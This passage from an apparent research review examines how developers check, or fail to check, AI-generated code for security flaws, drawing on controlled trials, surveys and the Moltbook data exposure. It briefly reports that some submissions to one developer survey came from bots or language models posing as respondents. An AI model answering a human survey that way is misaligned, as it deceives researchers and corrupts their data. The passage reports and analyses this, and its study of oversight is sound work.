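| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Two security tasks in Java | The researchers would assess security | No significant difference; no solution fully secure |

The programming language probably matters. The two trials that used only C found little effect, and C was also the exception in Perry's trial. The assistant in that trial often replied in JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, and nobody copied its answers directly, which left it little chance to do harm. But Sandoval's students did get usable C, so this can't be the whole explanation.

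The kind of mistake may matter more. Most of the tasks in Perry and colleagues' study had a secure solution that participants could look up. Those who handled file paths safely either already knew how or found out on the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less. The assistant also tended to choose code libraries whose documentation includes a warning that they are insecure. Users who pasted in the code probably would not have seen that warning, though they might have if they had looked up the library. An assistant can therefore make code less secure by replacing a search that would have turned up a secure solution or a warning.

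The students in Sandoval's study made many mistakes even without an assistant, because keeping track of memory in C is hard. Sandoval and colleagues point out that a model predicts a likely continuation of the code it receives, so its suggestions tend to match the quality of the surrounding code. If an assistant makes mistakes at the same rate as its user, it won't change the total much, even if the user never notices the assistant's mistakes.

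Inexperience does not seem to fully explain the poor results, because Mousavi's professionals produced no fully secure code either. They were freelancers working with unusually complicated APIs, and may not be typical of developers in companies that have security teams. Still, expecting experienced programmers to catch the errors easily looks too optimistic, because they also need to know the particular area of security.

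Participants in three of the four trials could tell that security mattered. Asare and colleagues, for example, told participants to write secure code, both verbally and in the written instructions. Warnings like these should make people more careful than usual, so the trials may overstate how closely people normally check the code.

It is hard to tell how much the choice of model matters because the researchers also changed so much else. The oldest models here date from the early days of Copilot, and even GPT-4o is well behind those of late 2026. A better model might write the secure version without being asked. The participants also used completions or a chat window, and none gave a whole task to a coding agent. An agent's user may see no code until there is a large diff, so results with agents could be quite different.

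The results are less contradictory than they appear. The four trials were small, so any that found no significant difference may have missed a moderate one. Sandoval's test rules out an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line, but only for one C program and under one of the two counting methods. Assistants could therefore still cause harm on tasks like Perry's.

### What people did with the flawed suggestions

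Some of the trials recorded what happened between the suggestion and the finished program, which tells us more directly whether people noticed flaws.

Sandoval and colleagues traced 564 bugs in the assisted students' code to their source. The students had written 60% of the lines by hand, and these contained 63% of the bugs. Suggestions they had accepted, and in some cases later modified, made up about 34% of the lines and contained 36% of the bugs, so line for line they were about as buggy as the students' own code. If the students had been filtering out bad suggestions effectively, the code they accepted should have been less buggy than what the model produced without them.

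As a rough check, the researchers also had the model write the whole program alone, asking it to try again whenever a function failed to compile. The five programs they inspected from code-cushman-001 had 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, compared with 2.21 for students who used the same model. Among functions that passed the tests, the model alone had more bugs, with 2.39 per function compared with 2.24 for the students. Five programs are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that having a person choose and edit the suggestions removed many of the flaws.

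One student's submission shows how an insecure suggestion could end up in submitted code. A function had to write an item's name, price and quantity as text into memory reserved by another part of the program. The assistant suggested C's `sprintf`, which writes the text however long it is, so a long item name would run past the end of the reserved memory and overwrite whatever came next. The safe choice was `snprintf`, which accepts a maximum length. That maximum, 100 characters, appeared near the top of the file the student was editing. The student, a second-year undergraduate who had used C before, submitted the suggestion unchanged, and it passed the basic tests.

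Sandoval and colleagues also followed one type of bug from suggestion to submission. When the program added an item to the list, it should have copied the item's name, but the faulty version saved only the memory address where the name was stored. If the program later freed that memory for other uses, the list would point to something else.

Twenty-four of the assisted students had this bug in their final code. For 17 of them, it had first appeared in a suggestion. Together, the 24 students saw 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53 of them.

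Students turned down 177 bad suggestions, but they may have been dismissing interruptions rather than judging the code. The assistant made a suggestion whenever a student paused for three-quarters of a second, and students rejected it just by continuing to type. One student received 69 suggestions with the bug, accepted only five and still finished with four copies of it. Another rejected all five buggy suggestions they saw and then made the same mistake twice by hand. Neither student seems to have recognised what was wrong.

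The pattern varied between students, and the table includes only those who ended up with the bug, so it leaves out anyone who spotted it every time. Still, Sandoval and colleagues found that students often changed details such as variable names in a suggestion but left its bugs in place. Someone can therefore read and edit at least part of the generated code without noticing the flaw.

Perry and colleagues measured editing by comparing each submitted answer with the most similar output from the assistant. They found that 87% of the secure answers involved significant edits, while the amount of editing in the other answers varied widely. Few people, then, got a secure answer by accepting the assistant's code as it was. This doesn't establish that editing makes code safer, because a secure answer has to differ from the assistant's version if that version is insecure. People who knew more about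 security may also have written more of the code themselves.

They also recorded how often people copied the assistant's output into their own code:

| Task | Outputs copied by people without security experience | Outputs copied by people with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| File access | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number formatting in C | 0% | 0% |

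These are shares of the assistant's outputs, not of its users. Someone who asked ten times and pasted only the last answer would have copied 10% of the outputs, even if that answer became their entire solution. People with security experience were much more selective on the encryption and database tasks, but not on the others. This suggests they could recognise some kinds of bad code and not others, although they may also have needed less help on those two tasks.

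One of Perry's participants had been programming for 44 years but had never taken a security class. The assistant gave him a solution to the signing task that lacked an import statement, the line that loads a library. The program failed with an error message, so he worked out that the import was missing and added it. He then wrote tests, saw that they passed and submitted the code, which was still insecure. He had checked the code carefully, but only for whether it worked, and the security flaw did not cause an error as the missing import had.

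Asare's participants accepted even more, about 84% of Copilot's suggestions, and later edited roughly a fifth of those. They accepted suggestions at almost the same rate on both problems but edited fewer of them on the harder one. Asare and colleagues think people may have stopped looking for a secure solution and settled for any solution. If so, people check suggestions less carefully when they need more help. The researchers couldn't trace individual vulnerabilities back to suggestions, so we can't infer from the acceptance rate how many of the accepted suggestions were insecure.

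People also rarely asked the assistant about security. Only about 4% of Perry's participants mentioned it in a prompt. In Mousavi's trial, seven of the 44 developers mentioned security, but five of those had copied the wording from the task description. Most of the developers also believed their code was secure.

The two who deliberately raised security had different results. One got the OAuth task working and then asked Copilot to review the code for security. Its recommendations included encrypting stored credentials. The advice was useful, but the developer changed nothing, so the flaws remained.

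The other developer told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code it first wrote accepted any certificate from any server, which would let an attacker impersonate the real server. Copilot included a note to replace that part before using the program in production. The developer asked it to double-check the security, and Copilot fixed the problem.

Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot, at the end of each of the 38 chat sessions they still had, to improve the code according to good security practice. On the connection task, it corrected the outdated or missing encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing server check in 42%. It did much worse on OAuth, where its advice covered protecting stored secrets but not three other missing protections. Copilot could therefore have repaired many of the connection flaws during the experiment if the developers had asked, but almost none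 did.

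## Whether users know when their code is flawed

Developers who think their code is secure have no reason to ask a colleague, read the documentation or have the assistant check its work. And if their team consults its security specialists only when an author feels unsure, the people most likely to spot a flaw won't see the code.

### How people rated their own answers

Perry and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that they had solved each task securely. The group with the assistant agreed more strongly on average than the control group on all five tasks, even though it gave fewer secure answers on four of them. Participants with the assistant also rated their incorrect answers more highly than the control group did on every task except file access.

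The assisted group had fewer correct answers than the control group on three of the tasks: 67% against 79% for encryption, 55% against 64% for signing, and 52% against 64% for the database. Its extra confidence in the security of its code therefore probably didn't come from having working programs more often.

Some participants explained why they trusted the assistant. One, who was very weak in JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another trusted it because "it used library functions", although the choice of library often made the code insecure on the signing task. A third couldn't remember whether an encryption key had to be a prime number, and decided to trust the assistant for the time being and test the code later.

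Generated code can also look finished when it isn't. One participant had been programming for 48 years and had taken a security class. For the encryption task, the assistant gave him code that used the EAX method, which produces the scrambled text and a tag, a short value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. The code returned only the scrambled text. According to Perry and colleagues, he concluded that the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code. If he had written the function himself, he would have had to decide what it should return, and he might have looked it up.

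Perry and colleagues also compared only the people whose encryption answers were insecure. Their belief that the answer was secure averaged 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. The gap is large, but the paper's breakdown of the answers implies that the 3.5 comes from about 17 people and the 2.0 from just two. One of those two had code that didn't work, which is an obvious reason for doubt.

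People with secure answers trusted the assistant less than people with insecure ones on all five tasks, but this comparison also rests on very few secure answers. On the file task, trust averaged 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among people with secure ones. On the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0. Only four people with the assistant solved the file task securely (eight if the average of 1.5 includes partly secure answers), and only one solved the signing task securely.

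Trust may have made people careless, but they gave their ratings after doing the work, so catching a flaw could instead have lowered their trust. Someone who realised that the check in `open_safe` lets requests reach files outside the folder would have replaced it and then reported little trust in the assistant. Knowing more about security could also have made people both more sceptical and better at the task.

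The comparison between the whole groups is sounder because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. But the control group had only 14 people, and Perry and colleagues report no significance test for the ratings.

### Professionals were confident with or without Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues asked their 44 professional developers whether they agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Each developer answered once about a task done with Copilot and once about a task done without it. Converted from percentages into people, the answers were:

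| Task | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connection, with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Secure connection, without | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| OAuth, with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| OAuth, without | 14 | 3 | 5 |

None of the solutions the researchers checked for security was fully secure. Yet developers believed their solutions were secure in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. On the OAuth task, 14 of those without Copilot thought they had solved it securely, but only ten had fully working code.

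In a study by Mousavi and colleagues, developers recognised that their solution was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without. Copilot may have made people less likely to notice problems, but its effect on their self-assessments wasn't statistically significant. Less experienced programmers judged their code less accurately, though that difference wasn't significant either.

Confidence may also be why only two of the developers deliberately mentioned security to Copilot, although they all knew the researchers would assess security.

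The standard was strict, so the developers' confidence may have been more justified than it looks. A developer who encrypted the connection and relied on Java's normal certificate check had done much of what was required, and may have meant only that by "securely". Freelancers may also be reluctant to tell a client that their own work is poor. But a developer who is satisfied with encryption and the normal certificate check won't go back and add the missing check on the server's identity.

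Because all the solutions were flawed, the trial can't show whether developers would have felt surer about a secure one. It does show that many professionals were confident in insecure code even without an assistant. The evidence that assistants add to this misplaced confidence is thin and comes mainly from Perry's experiment. For oversight, the confidence itself matters more than whether an assistant added to it, since the flaw is just as likely to be released either way.

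### Engineers who distrusted the tool and accepted its code

Ratings on a form show little about how people behave while they work. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them do a programming task using Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

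In the interviews, most of the engineers rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10, and the majority said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. One treated the AI as a slightly junior colleague and said, "I trust him, but not 100%". Another warned that generated code can "look correct but still be insecure".

For the practical part, they chose one of three tasks, none of which mentioned security. One was to write the part of a web service that lets users update their profiles. Each request contained a user's ID number, a display name and a short biography. The obvious solution looks up the profile with that ID and changes it. The flaw is that the sender chooses the ID, so anyone can edit another user's profile by sending a different number. Secure code takes the user's ID from the login session, or checks that the ID in the request matches the logged-in user.

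One engineer saw this problem in the agent's code immediately. Another, working on a different task, asked the agent after the first repair whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that overload a service with requests, which the engineer admitted he hadn't thought of. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

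The 14 participants had just been interviewed about security, which should have put it in their minds. Bappy and colleagues write in several places that none of them mentioned security in their first prompt, but in one place that 12 left it out. Either way, people who could describe the risks mostly didn't ask the agent to avoid them.

Bappy and colleagues explain this as a move from preventive to reactive security. An engineer who writes the profile update by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from, and may think of the danger then. When an agent writes it, the decision is already in the code, and the engineer has to notice it during review. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't watch the same people working without AI, so they can't say how many of these flaws the engineers would have avoided.

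The setting may also have made people less careful. One engineer was satisfied with his result for the study but said he wouldn't be in his job. Others may have felt the same without saying so.

The study also compared engineers by when they entered the profession. The "pre-AI" group had started before 2022, the "AI-era" group in 2022 or 2023, and the "AI-native" group from 2024 onwards. Among the engineers who did a task, one of the six pre-AI engineers, one of the four AI-era engineers and none of the four AI-native engineers dealt with a flaw that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Bappy and colleagues conclude that an engineer's group didn't reliably predict performance, and that specific security knowledge and habits of checking mattered more.

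However, only two of the 14 people succeeded, so the study could easily have missed a large difference between the groups. The line between the groups is also unclear, because two of the pre-AI engineers had only two years of experience when the researchers recruited them between November 2025 and January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a start before 2022. Nobody had more than five years of experience, so the comparison provides little evidence about Bainbridge's worry that skills will fade once the people who learned to do the work by hand have gone. Testing that would require engineers with much longer careers.

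### Why general distrust doesn't prevent confidence

Many developers say they are suspicious of generated code, which ought to make misplaced confidence in it rare. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) analysed 27 interviews and a set of Reddit discussions. When someone on Reddit wrote about using an assistant to generate code, or wanting to, the most common kind of reply was sceptical, warning that the code was often poor and that people shouldn't rely on it. But almost all the interviewees used assistants to write code. *Optimizing AI-Assisted Code Generation* (2024), a review that summarises the same research, reports that developers used assistants almost every day although more than half feared negative effects on security.

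Some of this apparent conflict may come from differences in who answers the surveys. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) surveyed developers and found that those who trusted generated code were more likely to use the tools. A survey that includes non-users may therefore find more distrust than there is among people who accept the code. Respondents with security experience were also more willing to trust generated code than those without. The survey is old, but this result is a reason not to assume that people who know about security will be wary.

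Selection can't explain why the engineers in Bappy's study expressed doubts and then accepted flawed code within the same hour. The better explanation is that a developer can believe that models often write insecure code and also believe that this particular function is fine. The two beliefs are consistent if most generated functions are in fact fine. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023), based on interviews with 17 developers, likewise separates people's general trust in a tool from how they evaluate a specific suggestion.

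Testing can turn the first belief into the second. Suppose a developer thinks that 40% of generated programs have a flaw, runs one of them and sees it pass the tests. The chance that it is flawed is now

P(flawed | passes) = P(passes | flawed) × P(flawed) ÷ P(passes).

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40% of programs are flawed. If the flaws are ordinary bugs, perhaps only 10% of flawed programs pass the developer's tests, compared with 90% of sound ones. Passing then lowers the chance that a program is flawed from 40% to about 7%. But if the tests never trigger the flaw, flawed programs pass as often as sound ones and the chance stays at 40%. For example, `open_safe` passes any test that requests only `/safedir/report.txt` and `/etc/passwd`. A wary developer who tests everything can therefore become confident with good reason in most cases, but without good reason when the flaw is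 in security.

People also compare the assistant with themselves. The participant who was weak in JavaScript could trust the assistant more than their own knowledge without thinking highly of it. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues said of AI tools, "It should know about these things better than me." People have the most trust of this kind in areas they know least about, where they are also least able to check the code.

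Others distrust AI but make exceptions for certain kinds of work. An engineer in the same study said he wouldn't trust AI to debug a program, but he picked setting up a new project as "something I would use AI for without any thought". The researchers had included that task partly to see whether people would think about secure default settings and how to handle secrets such as passwords, because such decisions are much harder to change later.

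Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, measured people's overall trust in generative AI separately from their confidence on specific tasks. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, about 18% of them in computing or mathematical occupations. The respondents described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Six other questions measured their overall trust.

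Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the tasks. They were less likely to say so when they were more confident in the AI for that task, and more likely when they were more confident in themselves. If this holds for code, a developer with a low opinion of AI in general may still check its code less on tasks where it seems good enough.

General trust did matter in another part of the survey, where Lee and colleagues asked whether AI had made various kinds of thinking more or less effortful, on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). For evaluating work, each extra point of confidence in the AI went with a score 0.23 lower. Higher overall trust, a different but related attitude, also went with less effort.

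Lee and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish causation. People may have more confidence in AI on easy tasks, which also need less thought. The researchers didn't check the quality of the AI's output, so thinking less about it may sometimes have been sensible. Respondents also sometimes confused less effort in doing the task with less effort in thinking critically about it, especially when they were happy with the result.

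People who accurately report thinking critically may still not have looked for security flaws. One respondent had asked Claude to write code for her web application. Her example of critical thinking was making sure the code ran without errors and then watching how it worked. That is a sensible check, but the profile update in Bappy's study would pass it because its flaw appears only when someone sends another user's ID.

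A reader who distrusts code in general still doesn't know which line to doubt. The engineer who spotted the profile flaw already knew how such code should establish who the user is, and she could see that the agent's version didn't do it. The engineer who asked about remaining concerns didn't know what was missing. A habit of asking can help even when someone feels sure of the code, as long as they keep to it when nothing seems wrong.

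## How often people read generated code at work

Checking generated code protects people only if they keep doing it on ordinary working days, when they have other things to finish and nobody is watching. Researchers have rarely been able to observe developers on those days. The best recordings are of small groups of developers using older tools. Studies of people who use coding agents are more recent, but most rely on what developers say about themselves.

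### What recordings and observation show

Usage logs are better at showing that somebody didn't read a change than that they did. Someone who approves 300 lines after ten seconds can't have read them, but someone who keeps a diff open for 20 minutes may have been studying it or may have been away from their desk. Logs from coding agents also tend to capture other decisions. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, which show how often users allowed actions automatically and how often they interrupted the agent, but not whether anyone read the code.

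For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 people doing programming tasks with GitHub Copilot. The participants then watched their recordings and labelled what they had been doing at each point, using 12 categories such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, and thinking about or verifying a suggestion. They spent about a fifth of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity.

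One of the 12 labels was for accepting a suggestion and putting off thinking about it. This can be sensible, because a suggestion is often easier to judge once it is part of the program. But it makes the number of accepted suggestions a poor measure of how often people check them. Copilot's log would look the same whether someone read a suggestion before accepting it, a minute later or never.

We can't tell whether a fifth of the time is a lot of attention without knowing how much code the participants had to check. That fifth also includes time spent deciding whether a suggestion was useful, not just whether it was safe. The participants were doing set tasks with an early version of Copilot, which usually proposed a few lines at a time.

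METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied developers in conditions closer to normal work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and the developers recorded their screens. The trial is best known for finding that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster.

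Three-quarters of the developers in the study said they read every line of code the AI generated. Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

It is worth checking whether the first two figures fit together. Nine per cent of an hour is about five and a half minutes. Depierre's limit for careful reading was 400 lines an hour, so in that time a developer could carefully read

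400 × 0.09 = 36 lines.

The developers spent some of the time cleaning up, which left even less for reading. If the AI produced more than about 36 lines for each hour of work, those who read every line must have read faster than Depierre recommends. Someone who says they read every line can therefore have read quite quickly. That wouldn't make these developers careless, because they had worked on their projects for years and could probably reject a bad approach at a glance.

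These developers were also unusually likely to read generated code, because they maintained established projects with demanding standards and knew their codebases well. They used early-2025 models, which produced less code per request than today's agents do. Mozannar's study and METR's defined the activity differently and covered different tools, so the drop from a fifth of the time in the first to 9% in the second doesn't show that people had begun to check less.

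People may read less of the generated code when they don't know the field. In Huang's study, only developers doing familiar tasks reviewed every change. The study had 13 participants, too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one because an unfamiliar diff takes longer to read and the reader gets less out of it. Skipping the diff therefore saves the most time for the developers who are least able to guess where the code might be wrong.

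### What heavy users of agents look at

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents for professional work at least once a week. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight: setting up the agent before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing what it had done. Only the last centres on reading finished code, so a developer can put a lot of effort into oversight without reading much code.

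The developers had difficulty reviewing code that an agent had written. One way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Wu and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that developers sometimes reviewed the final output but paid limited attention to the log of the agent's actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers opted for "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

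It is often reasonable for developers to read only the parts of a change that the tests don't cover, because they may catch more faults per hour that way than by reading everything with equal care. This becomes a problem when they rely on a test result instead of reading the code for faults that the test could never reveal, such as those in `open_safe`.

The findings come from interviews, so they are limited to what developers remembered and were willing to describe. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other companies reluctant to take part. Most of the developers had been programming for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose such people deliberately and expect less experienced developers to have more trouble. That seems likely when it comes to understanding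 the code. It is less clear that other developers read less of it, because people who use agents every day may have become more relaxed about them.

### What developers say in surveys

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Asked how they reviewed it, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

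Respondents could choose several methods, and not all of them require reading code. For example, someone who asked for a button that exports a report can compare the output with the requirements by clicking the button. The 44% who didn't select diffs may still have read the code another way, such as by opening the changed files in an editor. So neither figure gives the share of people who read the code.

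Later in the survey, half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This answer is probably more informative, because people have little reason to exaggerate it, whereas they do have a reason to exaggerate how carefully they review code. Distrusting the code doesn't help much in these cases, since the reader already knows they don't understand it and lacks the time to rewrite it.

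The published percentages don't show whether careful reviewers often approve code they don't understand. The two groups made up 52% and 50% of respondents, so the share in both could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. Careful reviewers were not significantly more careful than others about approving an agent's actions, as opposed to the code it wrote.

People who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. So were people who felt pressure to keep up with others. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency. But Wu and colleagues found only weak correlations, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.24 for monitoring and 0.21 for pressure. Spearman's ρ runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The correlations also don't establish which came first, since people who approve unclear code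 may find monitoring harder later, when they have to work with that code.

Some respondents were working against their own judgement. One complained that the AI "adds so many lines of code per change" and wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." More than half of respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said reviewing an agent's code was generally not challenging.

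The researchers recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, and about 53% of this final sample said they worked as software developers or engineers. The rejected submissions included 251 that were finished implausibly fast and five whose respondents admitted to being a bot or a language model. One rejected answer began, "A strong survey response would be:". Strict screening makes the remaining answers more credible, but the remaining people may also be more conscientious than average and so may review more code.

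#### Sonar's 48%

The most widely quoted figure comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, the company surveyed 1,149 people in technology jobs, mostly in software engineering, who had used AI at work in the past year. It reported that 96% didn't fully trust generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history).

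Sonar sells SonarQube, which checks code automatically, and the report ends with a chapter that calls the product "the essential verification layer for AI code". The company benefits if readers conclude that developers distrust AI and don't check its code. That is no reason to think Sonar invented the numbers, and it published enough detail for readers to see how it got them.

Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Their answers were:

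| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

The 48% includes only people who completely agreed that they always check. Another 27% somewhat agreed, which presumably means that they usually check. Only 14% disagreed, and they may still check much of the time. Someone who reads every substantial change but accepts an occasional line from Copilot without reading it would have to disagree, at least somewhat, that they "always" check.

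The 96% comes from a similar calculation. 4% completely agreed that they trusted generated code to work correctly, and Sonar counted everyone else, including those who somewhat agreed, as not fully trusting it. By counting only the strongest answer to each question, Sonar made trust look very rare and checking look less common than it may be. If it had counted everyone who agreed at all, it would have reported that 75% always check.

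In the same survey, 95% of respondents said they spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. The survey therefore doesn't support ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, which reported the result in its headline as "Nearly half of software developers don't check AI-generated code".

Sonar reports that 38% of developers said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing code written by colleagues, while 27% said it takes less. The headline also claims that the 38% skip the check because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code, but Sonar doesn't report that any of them gave this as a reason for not checking.

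But the 95% is also weak evidence that developers read generated code, because it combines reviewing with testing and correcting. A developer who runs the program, sees an error and asks the AI to fix it has made some effort without reading a line. A lot of code could go unread, and the survey doesn't measure how much.

ITPro also mentions an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith, in which 67% of developers said they actively review code before deployment. That is well above 48% and below 75%, and the wording is different again.

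#### Open-source contributors and the people who receive their code

Open-source developers report the most careful review. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey in which 61% of contributors said they reviewed AI-assisted code line by line and tested it comprehensively before submitting it. Only 5% reported minimal or no review, and about a third fell in between.

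The 61% is the highest figure in the three main surveys, even though it describes the most demanding behaviour:

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 1,149 people in technology jobs | Completely agree that they always check before committing | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 users of coding agents | Carefully review most or all generated code | 52% |
| Carter | Contributors in a survey of 234 open-source developers | Review line by line and test comprehensively before submitting | 61% |

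The strictest description didn't attract the fewest people, as it should have if everyone had the same habits and answered accurately. Differences between the samples may explain this. Open-source contributors often send code to strangers who can reject it in public, so they have good reason to read it first. They also know what they are supposed to say. Of the projects with a policy on AI, 76% require contributors to take responsibility for testing and line-by-line review, and 61% of contributors described themselves in almost the same words.

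The survey was also small, with 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, apparently the invitation to take part, asked readers to share their experience. People who answer such an invitation probably care more than most about how AI affects their projects.

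Maintainers, who receive the code, were less positive. They estimated that about 25% of the pull requests sent to them were low-quality AI-generated work, rising to 31% on projects with more than 50 contributors. Both accounts could be honest, because the contributors' figure counts people and the maintainers' figure counts pull requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 careful contributors send one pull request each and five careless ones send six each. The careless 5% would send 30 of the 125 pull requests, or 24%. Careless contributors may also be less likely to answer a survey about their habits.

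Some maintainers don't read all of this code either. According to Help Net Security, those without formal rules either read AI-assisted code themselves or trust contributors they know, and about a quarter have no check. Trusting a reliable contributor makes less sense if that person has begun to submit generated code and counts on the maintainer to catch mistakes, because each may assume that the other has read it. About one in five contributors never disclose that they used AI, so a maintainer may not know that a trusted contributor has started using it.

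### What people mean when they say they reviewed the code

Programmers use "review" for anything from working out what each line does to scrolling through a diff to see whether it looks roughly right, so people who read code very differently can truthfully give the same survey answer. Sonar's word "check" is even broader, because it also covers running the program.

A quick look can reveal that an agent changed the wrong file, deleted a test or wrote 500 lines for a job that needed 20. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said that when a pull request contained a lot of generated code, they paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex. An experienced developer can often see that without following the logic. But a quick look would not reveal the missing identity check in Bappy's profile task, because the code is shorter and tidier without it.

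Wu and colleagues also relied on respondents' memory of the past month, during which a daily user might have received hundreds of changes. People probably remember the difficult change they studied for an hour better than the 30 they approved between meetings. METR's developers thought AI had sped them up on tasks they had just finished, when it had slowed them down. Speed is different from care, but it is much easier to notice, so it would be surprising if people who misjudged it could say accurately what share of the code they had read closely.

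Most people also know they ought to read code before they use it, so some respondents claim more care than they take, even in an anonymous survey like that of Wu and colleagues. The effect is probably stronger in interviews with a researcher from the same company. The true shares of careful readers are therefore probably lower than reported, but no study has measured by how much. To measure the gap, a researcher would need to record a group of developers at work and separately ask them how they review code. METR came close with its recordings and its question about reading every line, but its sample was small and its developers were unusually expert.

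Many surveys of AI and programming didn't cover checking in detail. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 of them, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and found that only four covered quality assurance. Most concentrated on immediate productivity or single tasks, with little about working with agents. In their own survey of 57 people at a technology company, many respondents said they kept between a quarter and half of the generated code. Like METR's 44%, this shows that people were selective but not how they chose. They may have read the code and disliked it, or run it and seen it fail.

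### People who do not read the code, or cannot

Some people say they don't read the code at all. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He wrote that he talked to an AI coding tool, accepted every change and no longer read the diffs. When he got an error message, he pasted it in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. The point was to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

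People soon used the term more loosely. Sonar asked whether teams used AI for "vibe coding / creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code", and 48% said yes. That would include a team that generates most of a new project and reads every line, so the figure doesn't measure how many people vibe code in Karpathy's sense.

Even people who call their work vibe coding often look at some of the code. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed videos of long programming sessions in which people explained their work as they went. The programmers alternated between prompting the AI, scanning its code quickly, trying out the program and sometimes editing by hand. They decided how much to trust the tool along the way and did not accept everything. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still takes expertise, partly because someone has to evaluate code rapidly and know when to take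 over.

The people in these videos could program, and they knew they had an audience. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) covers a wider group, using 518 first-hand accounts from 101 sources that practitioners had published online. Many of these people skipped testing, used the AI's output without changing it or asked the AI to check its own work. Most considered the results fast but flawed. People who write about their experiences may have had unusually good or bad ones, so the accounts show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

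Someone who can't read code, like the healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study, has to judge a program by what it does. This doesn't work when the program does everything the user asks but also lets strangers do things they shouldn't.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a fault of this kind. Matt Schlicht launched the site in January 2026 and said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. They gained access to private messages between agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million tokens, the secret codes that let agents use their accounts. Anyone with a token could take over that agent's account and post in its name. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

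Moltbook's data was exposed because the site hadn't set up row-level security, a database feature that controls which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that lets a web page in a visitor's browser query the database directly. The page sends a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Publishing that key is normally safe because row-level security limits what visitors can do with it. Without that protection, Moltbook's key gave anyone access to all the data.

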